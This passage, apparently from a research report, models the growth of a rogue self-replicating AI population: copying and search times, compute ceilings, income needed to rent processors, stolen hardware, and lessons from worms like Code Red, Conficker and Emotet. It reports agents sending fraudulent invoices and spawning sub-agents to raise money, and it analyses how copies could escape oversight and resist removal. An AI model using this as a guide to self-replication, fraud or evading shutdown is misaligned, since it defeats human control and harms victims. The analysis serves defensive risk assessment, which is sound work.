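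Laboratory copying times also leave out the time spent finding a machine. Palisade didn't test that stage, but it thinks finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

Suppose a copy needs 100 hours to find each target and one more hour for the attempt. With a 19% success rate, the population doubles in just under 17 days. Cutting the copying time from an hour to six minutes would shorten the doubling time by less than four hours. Doubling the success rate would cut it to nine days, and halving the search time would have nearly the same effect. Searching for the next target while still installing on the last one would save a little time, but the search would still take up most of the time between attempts.

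Copying can also be slower outside a laboratory. Uploading the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B's weights at 20 megabits a second would take 13 hours. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which avoids this delay for any model whose weights are public.

Anthropic's figures for cheap devices give a more plausible range. With a setup time of 28 to 51 hours and a success rate of 45%, a population would double every two to four days, or in a little over a day in the best case with inherited notes. These figures leave out the time spent finding and breaking into devices, so real growth would be slower. The range is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that doubling would take days. It also suggests that the illustrative AI population used earlier, which doubles every five days when nothing limits its growth, is at least the right order of magnitude.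 A growth rate based on Palisade's 54 minutes per copy would be far too high.

### How fast replication skill is rising

A new AI copy has the same skills as the original, so it doesn't need the training that delays a militant group's recruits. The population still needs to know how to replicate, and if the model lacks that skill, so does every copy. A militant group with poor trainers may recruit a better one, but a population of identical copies has to improve its notes and tools, train itself further, or switch to a better model.

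Models have been improving quickly. Between Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B, which are the same size, the share of runs that took full control of the target rose from 36% to 81%, and the share that produced a working copy rose from zero to 13%. Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeds 81% of the time, so success rates can't rise much further and will soon stop being useful for measuring progress unless the tests get harder.

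The length of the hacking tasks that models can complete has no such upper limit, though it measures only the ability to break in. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks leading models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had outperformed the faster trend. Mythos also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, a much harder test of breaking in than Palisade's tests, which used single flaws.

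Those are closed models, which can't copy their own weights unless the weights escape from the developer. The AI Security Institute found that the best models that anyone can download matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If replication skill follows the same pattern, an open model as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 would have been due between June and September 2026. GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials are consistent with that, although Anthropic's test made the break-in trivial.

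## Hardware and money as the ceiling

A new copy needs a processor, which the population has to rent, buy or steal. According to Premise 4, this limit is too loose to help a defender.

The ceiling, K, is the lowest of several limits. Only some of the world's machines can run a given model. The population can get access to only some of those, and it has to pay to run most of the ones it gets. If ten million machines could run the model, 100,000 were up for rent, and the copies earned enough to rent 2,000, K would be 2,000. Shrinking the model so that it ran on another million machines would not raise K unless those machines were also cheaper.

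### How much hardware one copy takes

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of one processor or a few closely connected ones. Qwen3.6-27B, the small open model that copied itself across three continents in Palisade's test, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take 54 gigabytes, so the model fits on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* put the rent for an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour in May 2026. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair.

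The largest open models have about a trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, that is 1,000 gigabytes, slightly more than twelve H100s can hold. Cloud companies usually rent out H100s in servers of eight, so one copy would need two servers, which would cost $48 an hour at $3 an hour per processor. The leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, which may need more processors.

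Sixteen H100s can therefore hold either one copy of a strong model or sixteen copies of a weak one. The strong copy can work on many tasks at once, so the difference in useful work is smaller than the difference in the number of copies. An escaped frontier model could also train a smaller model on its own outputs, which Palisade mentions as one way to lower the hardware requirement. The population would then consist of models less capable than the one that escaped.

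Small models may not need a data centre. Palisade notes that its two smallest successful models could run on high-end gaming cards. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a Chinese platform was renting out one such card, the RTX 4090, for 1.92 yuan an hour, or about 27 cents. The 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so Qwen3.6-27B would fit only if compressed to about half a byte per parameter, which usually makes a model somewhat worse.

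### How many processors there are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought AI processors equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Installation takes months, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, the number running would now be 36 to 48 million.

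Nearly all of these processors are already in use. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together used somewhat less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open models.

Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But four of those five rent processors to other companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. The concentration may help defenders, who could reach most of the world's AI processors through five companies, but we can't infer from it how many processors a stranger could rent.

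No reliable figure exists for the number of processors available to rent. Most large customers have long contracts, so their processors are unavailable to anyone else. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in early 2026 that on-demand capacity, which customers can rent without a long commitment, had sold out. The firm's work on loans for processors also notes that the terms of rental deals rarely become public. A directory of cloud providers, viabandwidth (2026), counts the companies but not their chips, because it cannot verify inventories.

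The table below assumes that 1% of the processors running at the end of 2025 were available at short notice, and that a rogue population could earn $10 million a week. Both numbers are guesses. The small model runs on one processor and the large one on sixteen.

| Limit | Copies of a small model | Copies of a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| All AI processors running at the end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 750,000–1 million |
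| 1% of them, available at short notice | 120,000–160,000 | 7,500–10,000 |
| Rent that $10 million a week would cover | 40,000 | 1,200 |

The first row is also a rough estimate, because H100-equivalents measure speed, while a copy mainly needs memory. The row also leaves out gaming cards, so more machines could hold a small model than it shows. Still, the population in this example would need several times as much money before the supply of processors limited its growth.

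### Several hundred million copies

Discussions of AI populations often cite a much larger number from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year with the computing power used to train it.

Karnofsky assumed, based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The operations used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or about 317 million copies for a year.

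An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, enough to run 20 of these copies if memory isn't a limit. Running all 317 million at once would take about 16 million H100s at their theoretical top speed. That equals Epoch AI's higher estimate of all the AI processors running in the world at the end of 2025.

Karnofsky's example describes what a single company could do with its own data centres in about 2036, when one might have that much hardware. An escaped copy has the weights but not the processors, so it starts with whatever hardware it can steal or pay for. The figure would apply to a rebellion among copies already running in the company's data centres, but then everyone would know where the hardware was.

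Karnofsky starts from the calculation and then argues that copies with human-level skills could earn money and rent more hardware, perhaps reaching a population of billions. Whether a fugitive population could do the same depends on how much each copy earns.

### Growth by reinvestment

Let y be a copy's income per week, c its running cost, and s the cost of starting another copy. N copies together have a surplus of N(y − c) a week, which pays for N(y − c)/s new ones. Dividing by N gives the growth rate that money allows:

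r = (y − c)/s

The population grows at this rate or at the rate its replication skill allows, whichever is lower. If income only covers running costs, r is zero. *Self-Sovereign Agent* calls this the break-even condition, and the costs it lists include model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. The formula assumes the copies reinvest everything. If half of the surplus goes to a human who launched the first copy, growth is half as fast.

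Starting a copy on a rented machine costs more than an hour's rent. The population pays for failed attempts, opens accounts, perhaps buys a false identity to get past a cloud company's checks, and covers the new copy's rent until it finds work. Suppose all this adds up to two weeks of running costs.

At $1.50 an hour, the middle of Palisade's range, an A100 costs $252 a week. With $48 for tools, storage and fees, c is $300 and s is $600.

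| Weekly income per copy | Weekly surplus | Growth rate (r) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | −$100 | Negative once savings run out | None |
| $300 | $0 | 0 | None |
| $360 | $60 | 0.1 a week | 7 weeks |
| $600 | $300 | 0.5 a week | 10 days |
| $900 | $600 | 1 a week | 5 days |

The last row has the same growth rate as the illustrative AI population that doubled every five days. To finance that growth, each copy would have to earn about $5.40 every hour of the day, three times what it costs to run.

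Removals raise the income a population needs to hold steady. If defenders shut down a share h of the copies each week, and each shutdown wastes the full cost s of starting a copy, y must be at least c + hs. At the removal rate used earlier, 0.7 a week, the minimum is $720 instead of $300. The loss is smaller if unspent money remains in a digital wallet after the machine is gone, and larger if defenders can also freeze the wallet.

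Rents matter for the same reason, and they rose sharply in 2026. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites another data source showing that H100 rents were up 35% for the year by October, and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January. If A100 rents rose by the same 35%, and the start-up cost rose with them, a population earning $600 per copy would double every 18 days instead of every 10.

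Buying processors would avoid the rent but make growth much slower. SMM reports one quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server. Such a server normally holds eight processors, so each costs about $60,000. A copy with its own processor might spend $70 a week on electricity and services. With an income of $600 a week, it would need more than two years to pay for a second processor. If many copies pooled their savings, the population would double about every 18 months, compared with 17 months for the illustrative militant group.

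A rogue AI population that can copy itself in an hour can still grow as slowly as a militant group if it has to buy each new machine. Renting machines makes fast growth affordable, but it also makes the population dependent on companies that could refuse its business.

### What agents have earned

Agents can already spend money on copies. In February 2026, an agent called Molty21 used a Bitcoin wallet to rent a server and buy credits from an AI service, then started a second agent on the server, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*. This was not an escape, since Molty21's developer had set up the agent and both agents relied on models that other companies hosted.

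Automaton, another project from the same month, is designed to pay for its own copying. According to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, the agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays its own bills, and uses any profit to create and fund a copy. The experiment ends if the wallet is empty. Pplware reports no earnings, so the design is little evidence that an agent can fund its own copies in practice.

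*Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a report of the most favourable case here, a 2025 agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That would have covered a week's rental of an A100 at the bottom of Palisade's price range, with about $30 left over, but it falls $100 short in the worked budget. A second copy publishing another 2,000 posts on the same platform probably wouldn't have earned as much.

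Tests with newer models and real money had worse results. In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* put an agent in charge of a working iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and an instruction to grow the business. The agent improved the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue, and the day cost $447. About $100 of that came out of the agent's accounts, and the rest presumably paid for running the model.

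Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven leading models. Each had 72 hours, a computer, a bank account with $300, and instructions to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts. Access to the models cost another $2,800, or roughly $930 a week for each model, even though nearly all of them chose to sleep most of the time.

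These agents used expensive hosted models. A copy running its own weights on an A100 would have had lower costs but a weaker model. The researchers had also opened bank and payment accounts for the agents, which a rogue copy would have to get for itself.

The zero may understate what dishonest agents could earn. When its emails hit a sending limit, the agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices. The invoices averaged $247, so little more than one payment a week would have covered a weekly running cost of $300. But people complained within the three days, email services blocked the agent, and one recipient of another agent's messages started a public thread about the spam. Dishonest income therefore raises the removal rate as well as y.

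In November 2026 a developer told several of the newest models that their owner had died. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, noticed that its subscription would run out, opened a cryptocurrency wallet and started about 40 smaller agents to look for money. According to the developer's account in OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, it won about $5 in 30 hours from online contests for AI systems. That is about $28 a week for all the agents together.

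None of these cases shows an agent earning enough to pay for a growing population, but the cases are few and short, and human businesses also need more than three days to find customers. In 2025 the best agents completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, and models have improved a lot since then. The Bottleneck Labs agents could already build products but had trouble getting strangers to pay for them. It is less clear how fast agents are getting better at selling.

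### Competition among copies

Even if one copy could earn $900 a week, 100,000 copies might not earn that much each. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that if people could copy minds cheaply, wages would fall to about the cost of running one more copy. As long as a copy earns more than it costs, somebody profits by making another, and the extra copies push down the price of their work until the profit is gone. Hanson was writing about emulations of human brains, but the argument applies to any worker that is cheap to copy.

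Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that digital minds in general could multiply much faster than an economy grows, so their average income would fall to subsistence unless something limited their reproduction. For an AI copy, subsistence means earning just enough to pay for hardware rental, electricity and whatever services it needs.

This turns the reinvestment formula into the logistic equation. Suppose the first copy earns y₀ a week and income per copy falls in a straight line as the population grows, until it equals the running cost at K copies. The surplus per copy is then (y₀ − c)(1 − N/K), and dividing by s gives a growth rate of:

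((y₀ − c)/s) × (1 − N/K)

Cheaper or more reliable copying lowers s but doesn't change K, the population size at which another copy can no longer earn enough to cover its running costs. K rises only if the market grows or processors get cheaper.

If the first copy earned $900 a week and K were 10,000, a population of 5,000 would earn $600 per copy, and its growth rate would be half what it was at the start. At 10,000, each copy would earn $300 and growth would stop. Defenders who removed copies at a rate of 0.7 a week would hold the population at 3,000, where each copy would earn the $720 needed to replace the losses.

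Rogue copies would also have to compete with lawful ones. A company can run the same open model, sign a long contract and advertise under its own name. SemiAnalysis put a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. By October, a customer without such a contract was paying the cloud company Nebius $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Part of the gap reflects the rise in prices between those months, but renting without a long commitment usually costs more, and a rogue population that expects to lose its machines needs to rent that way.

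If competition drives the price of a type of work down to what a lawful copy costs to run, a rogue copy with higher costs loses money on every job. That work then can't support any rogue copies, however good they are. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions a model that could run for about a dollar an hour under certain configurations. A customer who can lawfully hire that model has little reason to pay a stranger's agent $5.40 for the same work.

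Prices won't reach that level immediately. Customers pay for reliability and convenience as well as computing, and an agent that finds a neglected niche could do well until others copy it. Hanson's argument also doesn't cover work that lawful companies refuse to do, such as fraud or breaking into computers. Rogue copies would therefore tend to end up in crime even if they had no preference for it, because lawful copies don't undercut them there. The other way to compete is to steal the processors and so pay no rent.

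### Stolen processors

On a stolen processor, c is close to zero and s is only the effort of breaking in. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a computer worm that uses stolen processors. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable processor, it installs an open language model there to plan further attacks. It also spreads to weaker machines, which send their questions to the nearest machine with a model. In fifteen week-long tests on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to about 20 on average. Guan and colleagues conclude that an extra infection costs the attacker nothing.

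This is right about money, since the population can grow without customers and the budget above no longer limits it. But an infected machine counts as a copy only if it runs the model itself. A hijacked camera that sends its queries to a model elsewhere is a tool of that copy, and if defenders shut down the machine running the model, every device that depends on it loses the ability to plan until it finds another. The population is therefore limited by the number of vulnerable machines that can hold a model, and Palisade points out that few internet-facing servers have the right processors.

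Weak machines add little computing power, even in very large numbers. The fleet of hijacked devices in Anthropic's estimate was equivalent to at most about 40 H100s, which anyone could rent for $120 an hour at $3 each. Hijacking such devices is therefore worth very little, unless the aim is to be hard to shut down.

The owner of a hijacked server may also notice the theft, whereas a cloud provider has no reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no trouble. An H100 that rents for $3 an hour brings in $72 a day, and capacity is so scarce that few owners leave one idle. Palisade lists unusual processor use, new model-serving software and network scanning among the signs of a copy, along with the large file transfers.

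The earlier example of a copy that needs 100 hours to find each target shows the effect of this exposure. That population doubled in about 17 days with no removals, so r is 0.29 a week. If owners discover half of the intrusions within ten days, the median that Palisade cites for companies, and the risk stays constant over time, then h is about 0.49 a week. The population then halves roughly every 25 days.

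If the copies could find targets in 50 hours instead of 100, the same population would grow, though it would take about eight weeks to double. The outcome therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured outside a laboratory. Owners may also notice the loss of an H100 sooner than an ordinary intrusion, or later if the copy runs only at night.

A copy could instead hijack someone's cloud account. It would get good processors immediately at the victim's expense, but the charges would expose it when the bill arrived, if not sooner.

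A rogue population can avoid paying for hardware by stealing it, but a population on stolen machines loses copies faster than one that rents. A population with enough income would presumably rent, and one without it would have to steal and accept the losses. Cutting off honest earnings therefore helps defenders even though it can't stop theft, because it pushes copies onto machines whose owners want them gone.

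### A forecast of 100,000 rogue copies

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives dates and numbers for the growth of a rogue AI population in a scenario that branches off from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In it, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a company releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some users deploy the model carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with cryptocurrency and instructions to replicate. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and a million in early 2027.

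Money drives most of this growth. In November 2026, 70% of the copies focus on earning money, legally or illegally, and spend most of their income on more compute. Another 20% carry out cyberattacks, initially with funding from governments.

The numbers come from a supporting analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", which estimates a saturation level where bottlenecks make further growth difficult. Growth in the scenario roughly follows a logistic curve, exponential at first and slower later. If there had been 1,000 copies in June, they would have had to double about every three weeks to reach 100,000 by November. Reaching a million by April takes a doubling every six or seven weeks, and reaching 1.7 million in mid-2027 takes one about every four months. A reply under *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, apparently from Ånestrand, attributes the ceiling to model size, because the stolen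 model that takes over in 2027 is too large for more than a few million copies.

The worked budget offers a check on these figures. At $300 a week each, 100,000 copies of a small model would cost about $1.6 billion a year to run. They would need fewer than 1% of the AI processors that were running at the end of 2025, so hardware would be no obstacle if they could get access to it. A million copies of a trillion-parameter model, using sixteen H100s each, would take up the entire end-of-2025 stock and cost more than $400 billion a year in rent. A population of a million is plausible only if the model is much smaller or if many of the copies share hardware. If they share hardware, a count of loaded models would give a much lower number.

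The first date in Ånestrand's scenario has now passed. Open models could copy themselves onto easy targets by May 2026, so the scenario was roughly right about when that ability would appear. But by early December nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue population of any size. Some copies could be hiding, though 100,000 hidden copies are much less plausible, because they would need well over a billion dollars a year in income or stolen computing, and in the scenario governments are already hunting them.

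Low earnings are a likely reason for the difference. The scenario assumes that copies earn more than they cost, while the agents in the 2026 experiments earned almost nothing. Other possible reasons are that few people tried to launch such copies, or that real targets are much harder than Palisade's.

The missed date is weak evidence about later years. A population that depends on its own income can't grow while y is below c, but grows quickly soon after y passes c. In the worked budget, a population goes bankrupt when each copy earns $280 a week but doubles every ten days when each earns $600. So there might be no small, slowly growing population beforehand to serve as a warning.

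## Worms and botnets as populations that grew by copying

Nobody has measured a rogue AI population outside a laboratory, but simpler programs have been copying themselves onto other people's computers since at least 1988. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. A botnet is a set of infected machines, called bots, under one controller, who may have used a worm to infect them. A new copy of a worm can do everything the original could, with no recruitment or training. Worms are therefore the closest historical test of whether defenders can wear down a population that grows by copying.

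### Fast worms and large worms

In June 2001 a security company published details of a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July. It was meant to attack addresses at random, but a mistake made every copy work through the same list, so new copies mostly attacked machines that earlier ones had already tried. A version without the mistake began to spread on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 machines infected in under 14 hours.

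Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimate that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The program was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single message that each copy could send without waiting for a reply. Mirai, which infected cameras, video recorders and home routers from August 2016, started more slowly than either.

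| Worm | Early doubling time | Largest measured size |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 machines |
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | 359,000 |
| Mirai (2016) | 75 minutes | 600,000 |

Among these three, faster growth went with a smaller population. Three cases can't establish a rule, and the counts aren't directly comparable, since Code Red's is a total over one day and Mirai's is the number active at one time. But they fit the claim that a population's growth rate doesn't determine its maximum size. Slammer doubled about 260 times as fast as Code Red but ran out of machines at a smaller size, because fewer machines had the flaw it needed.

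Cleaning infected machines one at a time could not have kept up with growth like this. In the logistic equation, holding a population at half its ceiling takes a removal rate of r/2. To achieve that, defenders would have had to clean each machine an average of 1 hour 47 minutes after infection for Code Red, and 25 seconds after infection for Slammer. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, but the next copy that found the machine could infect it again. On 19 July, so many copies were searching that many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

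Slammer was about as easy to filter as a worm can be, because its messages all looked alike and used a channel that little else depended on. Within an hour, many networks were blocking them. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

The number of vulnerable machines also affected how fast these worms grew, because they searched at random. An average copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second in its early phase. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, it would find one every 14 seconds. That gives a doubling time of ten seconds, close to the one Moore and colleagues measured. If owners had patched half of those machines beforehand, Slammer could have infected only half as many, and each doubling would have taken twice as long.

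This makes patching more effective than the earlier examples implied. The illustrative AI population, with a growth rate of 1 a week, a removal rate of 0.7 a week and a ceiling of 1,000, settles at 300 copies. Halving only the ceiling reduces that to 150. But if the copies find machines by random search, and searching takes up most of their time, halving the number of open machines also cuts the growth rate to about 0.5 a week. Removals then exceed growth, and the population dies out.

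### Patches, network operators and old computers

Code Red's first big outbreak ended because the worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and attack the White House's website instead. When it began spreading again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 machines in a day, 23% fewer than before. Moore and colleagues attributed the difference to patching.

Researchers checked 10,000 of the previously infected machines every day. In late July the number with the patch rose by only about 1.5% a day, although many news reports predicted that the worm would return. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm came back. Some owners probably didn't know they were at risk. Active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, so many of the machines seem to have been office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

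Mirai, which its developers kept changing, initially spread by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. It infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reports that it then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. Restarting a device removed Mirai, so the botnet must have been constantly losing devices. It presumably held its size by reinfecting them, since their passwords hadn't changed.

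In late November a new variant used a flaw in home routers, which gave it more devices to infect, and the population jumped to 600,000. The gain didn't last, and Antonakakis and colleagues think the best explanation is that Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, soon patched its customers' routers. The original population shrank too. When the observations ended in February 2017, about 100,000 devices were still infected.

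Much of that decline happened on a few networks. Between September and February, Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5% of its infections, and the Vietnamese provider VNPT lost 90%. Such steep falls suggest that the companies intervened, though the study doesn't establish how. Ten networks had 44% of all infections in September, so a few companies could greatly reduce the total without visiting customers' homes.

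The 100,000 figure may not have been a new steady level. The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017) reports that a security firm found 34,062 internet addresses with signs of Mirai between July and September 2017. The firm used a different method, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Mirai had evidently survived for a year.

### Conficker without its owners

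Conficker spread among Windows computers from November 2008. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's owners needed to register only one to reach the machines, so defenders had to block all 250. From early 2009, a group of companies and researchers blocked the full list almost without fail. After two lapses in March, the owners updated part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, but the defenders still kept most of the machines out of the owners' reach.

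The number of infected machines nevertheless rose for nearly two more years. Copies didn't need instructions to infect other computers. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, fitted a logistic curve to the growth phase in each of 62 countries and concluded that Conficker peaked in late 2010 because it had run out of vulnerable machines. Neither patches nor arrests explain the timing, because the patches had been available since early 2009 and police made no arrests until mid-2011.

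The decline was slow. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders had cut them off.

Several countries had set up national centres to tell people their computers were infected and help clean them, but Conficker infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. One possible reason is that internet providers ignored Conficker because it no longer received commands. But two North American providers that did warn their customers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

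Some infections probably disappeared when people replaced old computers, but the evidence for this is modest. Conficker declined only slightly faster in countries that abandoned the vulnerable versions of Windows more quickly. In many countries it declined more slowly than those versions did, so people with infected machines seem to have been less likely than average to upgrade. Conficker's peak also varied greatly between countries. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, differences in software piracy and technological development explained 78% of the remaining variation. People with pirated software often turn off automatic updates, which could have closed the flaw and removed the worm.

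Whether the defense against Conficker succeeded depends on what the defenders wanted, because the population of infected machines lasted for years but its owners could hardly use it.

### A botnet that came back

Emotet spread mainly through email, and criminals used it to get into computers and install other malicious software, including ransomware. It infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced in January 2021 that investigators from eight countries had taken control of its servers.

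The police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a file to cut them off from the operators, according to Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021). HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* reports that a module from the German police uninstalled Emotet from those computers on 25 April. The police could remove Emotet from more computers than any help centre could because the bots accepted updates from whoever controlled the servers.

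Emotet returned in November 2021. Its operators had set up new servers, and another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on machines TrickBot had already infected. Researchers quoted in The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* thought the botnet didn't seem very large at first. By March 2022 it had about 130,000 bots in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022).

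That is 8% of the earlier figure, but the comparison is rough because the 1.6 million covers nine and a half months and the 130,000 less than four. Totals over long periods can be far larger than the number of machines infected at any one time. With Code Red, researchers saw two million infected addresses in two weeks but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes, largely because machines kept changing addresses.

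Police had removed nearly all of Emotet's bots, so the survivors did not rebuild it. It came back because police had arrested only two people, and others still at large had the program and a partner who could supply infected machines. The botnet went quiet again in July 2022 and resumed in November, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*, so even a long silence did not mean it had ended.

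In a later operation against Qakbot, a botnet that had infected more than 700,000 computers, the authorities again deleted the software in bulk. They also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Losing that money should make it harder for the operators to start again.

### Where an AI copy differs from a worm

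Well-known worms are a biased sample, because people study the ones that spread. Moore and colleagues list several worms between 1988 and Code Red that infected few machines. The cases above therefore show what copying can do under favorable conditions, but they make success look more common than it is.

Size is the most obvious difference between worms and AI models. The weights of the larger model in Palisade's replication tests took up about 300 million times as much space as the Slammer worm. A worm can also run on almost anything, including a cheap camera, while an AI copy needs a scarce and expensive processor. Both differences help defenders because they slow copying and leave fewer machines to copy to.

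The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues built spread from one machine to about 20 in a week. It doubled every 1.6 days on average, roughly sixty times as long as Code Red took, even though the test network had no defences and every machine had a flaw the worm could use. Its early growth was linear rather than exponential, meaning that additional copies did not speed it up as they should have. The network was so small that the copies may have been trying the same few targets.

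Even these times may be too short, because the machines in the main experiment shared a pool of processors, so the worm didn't have to install a model on each powerful machine it captured. In a separate test, it completed the full installation in 22 of 32 attempts.

If the population doubled every 1.6 days, defenders could hold it at half its ceiling by removing each copy after four to five days on average. That is much more achievable than the 1 hour 47 minutes required for Code Red, although companies take a median of ten days to detect ordinary intrusions, which would still be too slow. Removing copies one by one, which was hopeless against the fast worms, could therefore help limit a population of AI copies.

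AI copies should also find it harder to hide on neglected machines. Conficker lasted because infected computers still worked well enough that their owners ignored the problem. The owner of an expensive processor is much less likely to ignore an intruder. Copies on forgotten household devices might last as long as Conficker did, but they would have very little computing power.

AI copies leave larger traces than a worm does, which would give a defender more to look for. But the traces are less uniform, so no single filter would catch every copy. Network operators could block Slammer with one rule because all its messages were alike. The copies in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* moved their files and set themselves up in different ways from run to run.

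Seizing control servers would achieve much less against AI copies that make their own decisions. Conficker's copies could do little on their own except spread, so cutting them off made them nearly harmless. An AI copy that loses contact with the others can still earn money, attack other machines and make plans. It also has no reason to accept an order to uninstall itself, so defenders could not remove the copies in bulk that way, as they did with Emotet.

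The AI's clearest advantage over an ordinary worm is its ability to adapt. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed set of flaws, and patching them stops it unless a person writes a new version. A simple mistake held Code Red back for a week until somebody corrected it. Guan and colleagues' worm works out a different attack for each target, so patching one flaw blocks only one of its ways in.

It could also read published warnings to exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with such flaws. Patches came out about two weeks before Code Red and about six months before Slammer, and hundreds of thousands of machines still lacked them. Owners would have far less time to patch if copies could act on a warning within days. Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders could adapt the same system to find and repair flaws first,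 which would help on machines whose owners install the repairs.

However, an AI population would gain less than Mirai did from finding a new way to break into devices. Mirai's new variant infected hundreds of thousands of routers because its program was small enough to run on them, but those routers would add hardly any capacity for running copies of an AI.

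## Defection, shared weaknesses and ageing skills among copies

Copies of an ordinary computer worm all behave alike because they run the same fixed program. Copies of an AI model also start out alike, but a language model's behaviour depends on the text in its context as well as its weights, and each copy soon accumulates different text. Premise 3, that every new copy is a fully skilled member, therefore applies to a copy when it starts running. The copy might become less useful later, as militants can after they join.

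### Loyalty

Militant groups have to worry about informers and deserters, but a new copy of an AI needs no vetting because it starts with its source's dispositions. Those dispositions can change only later, through what the copy reads or through further training.

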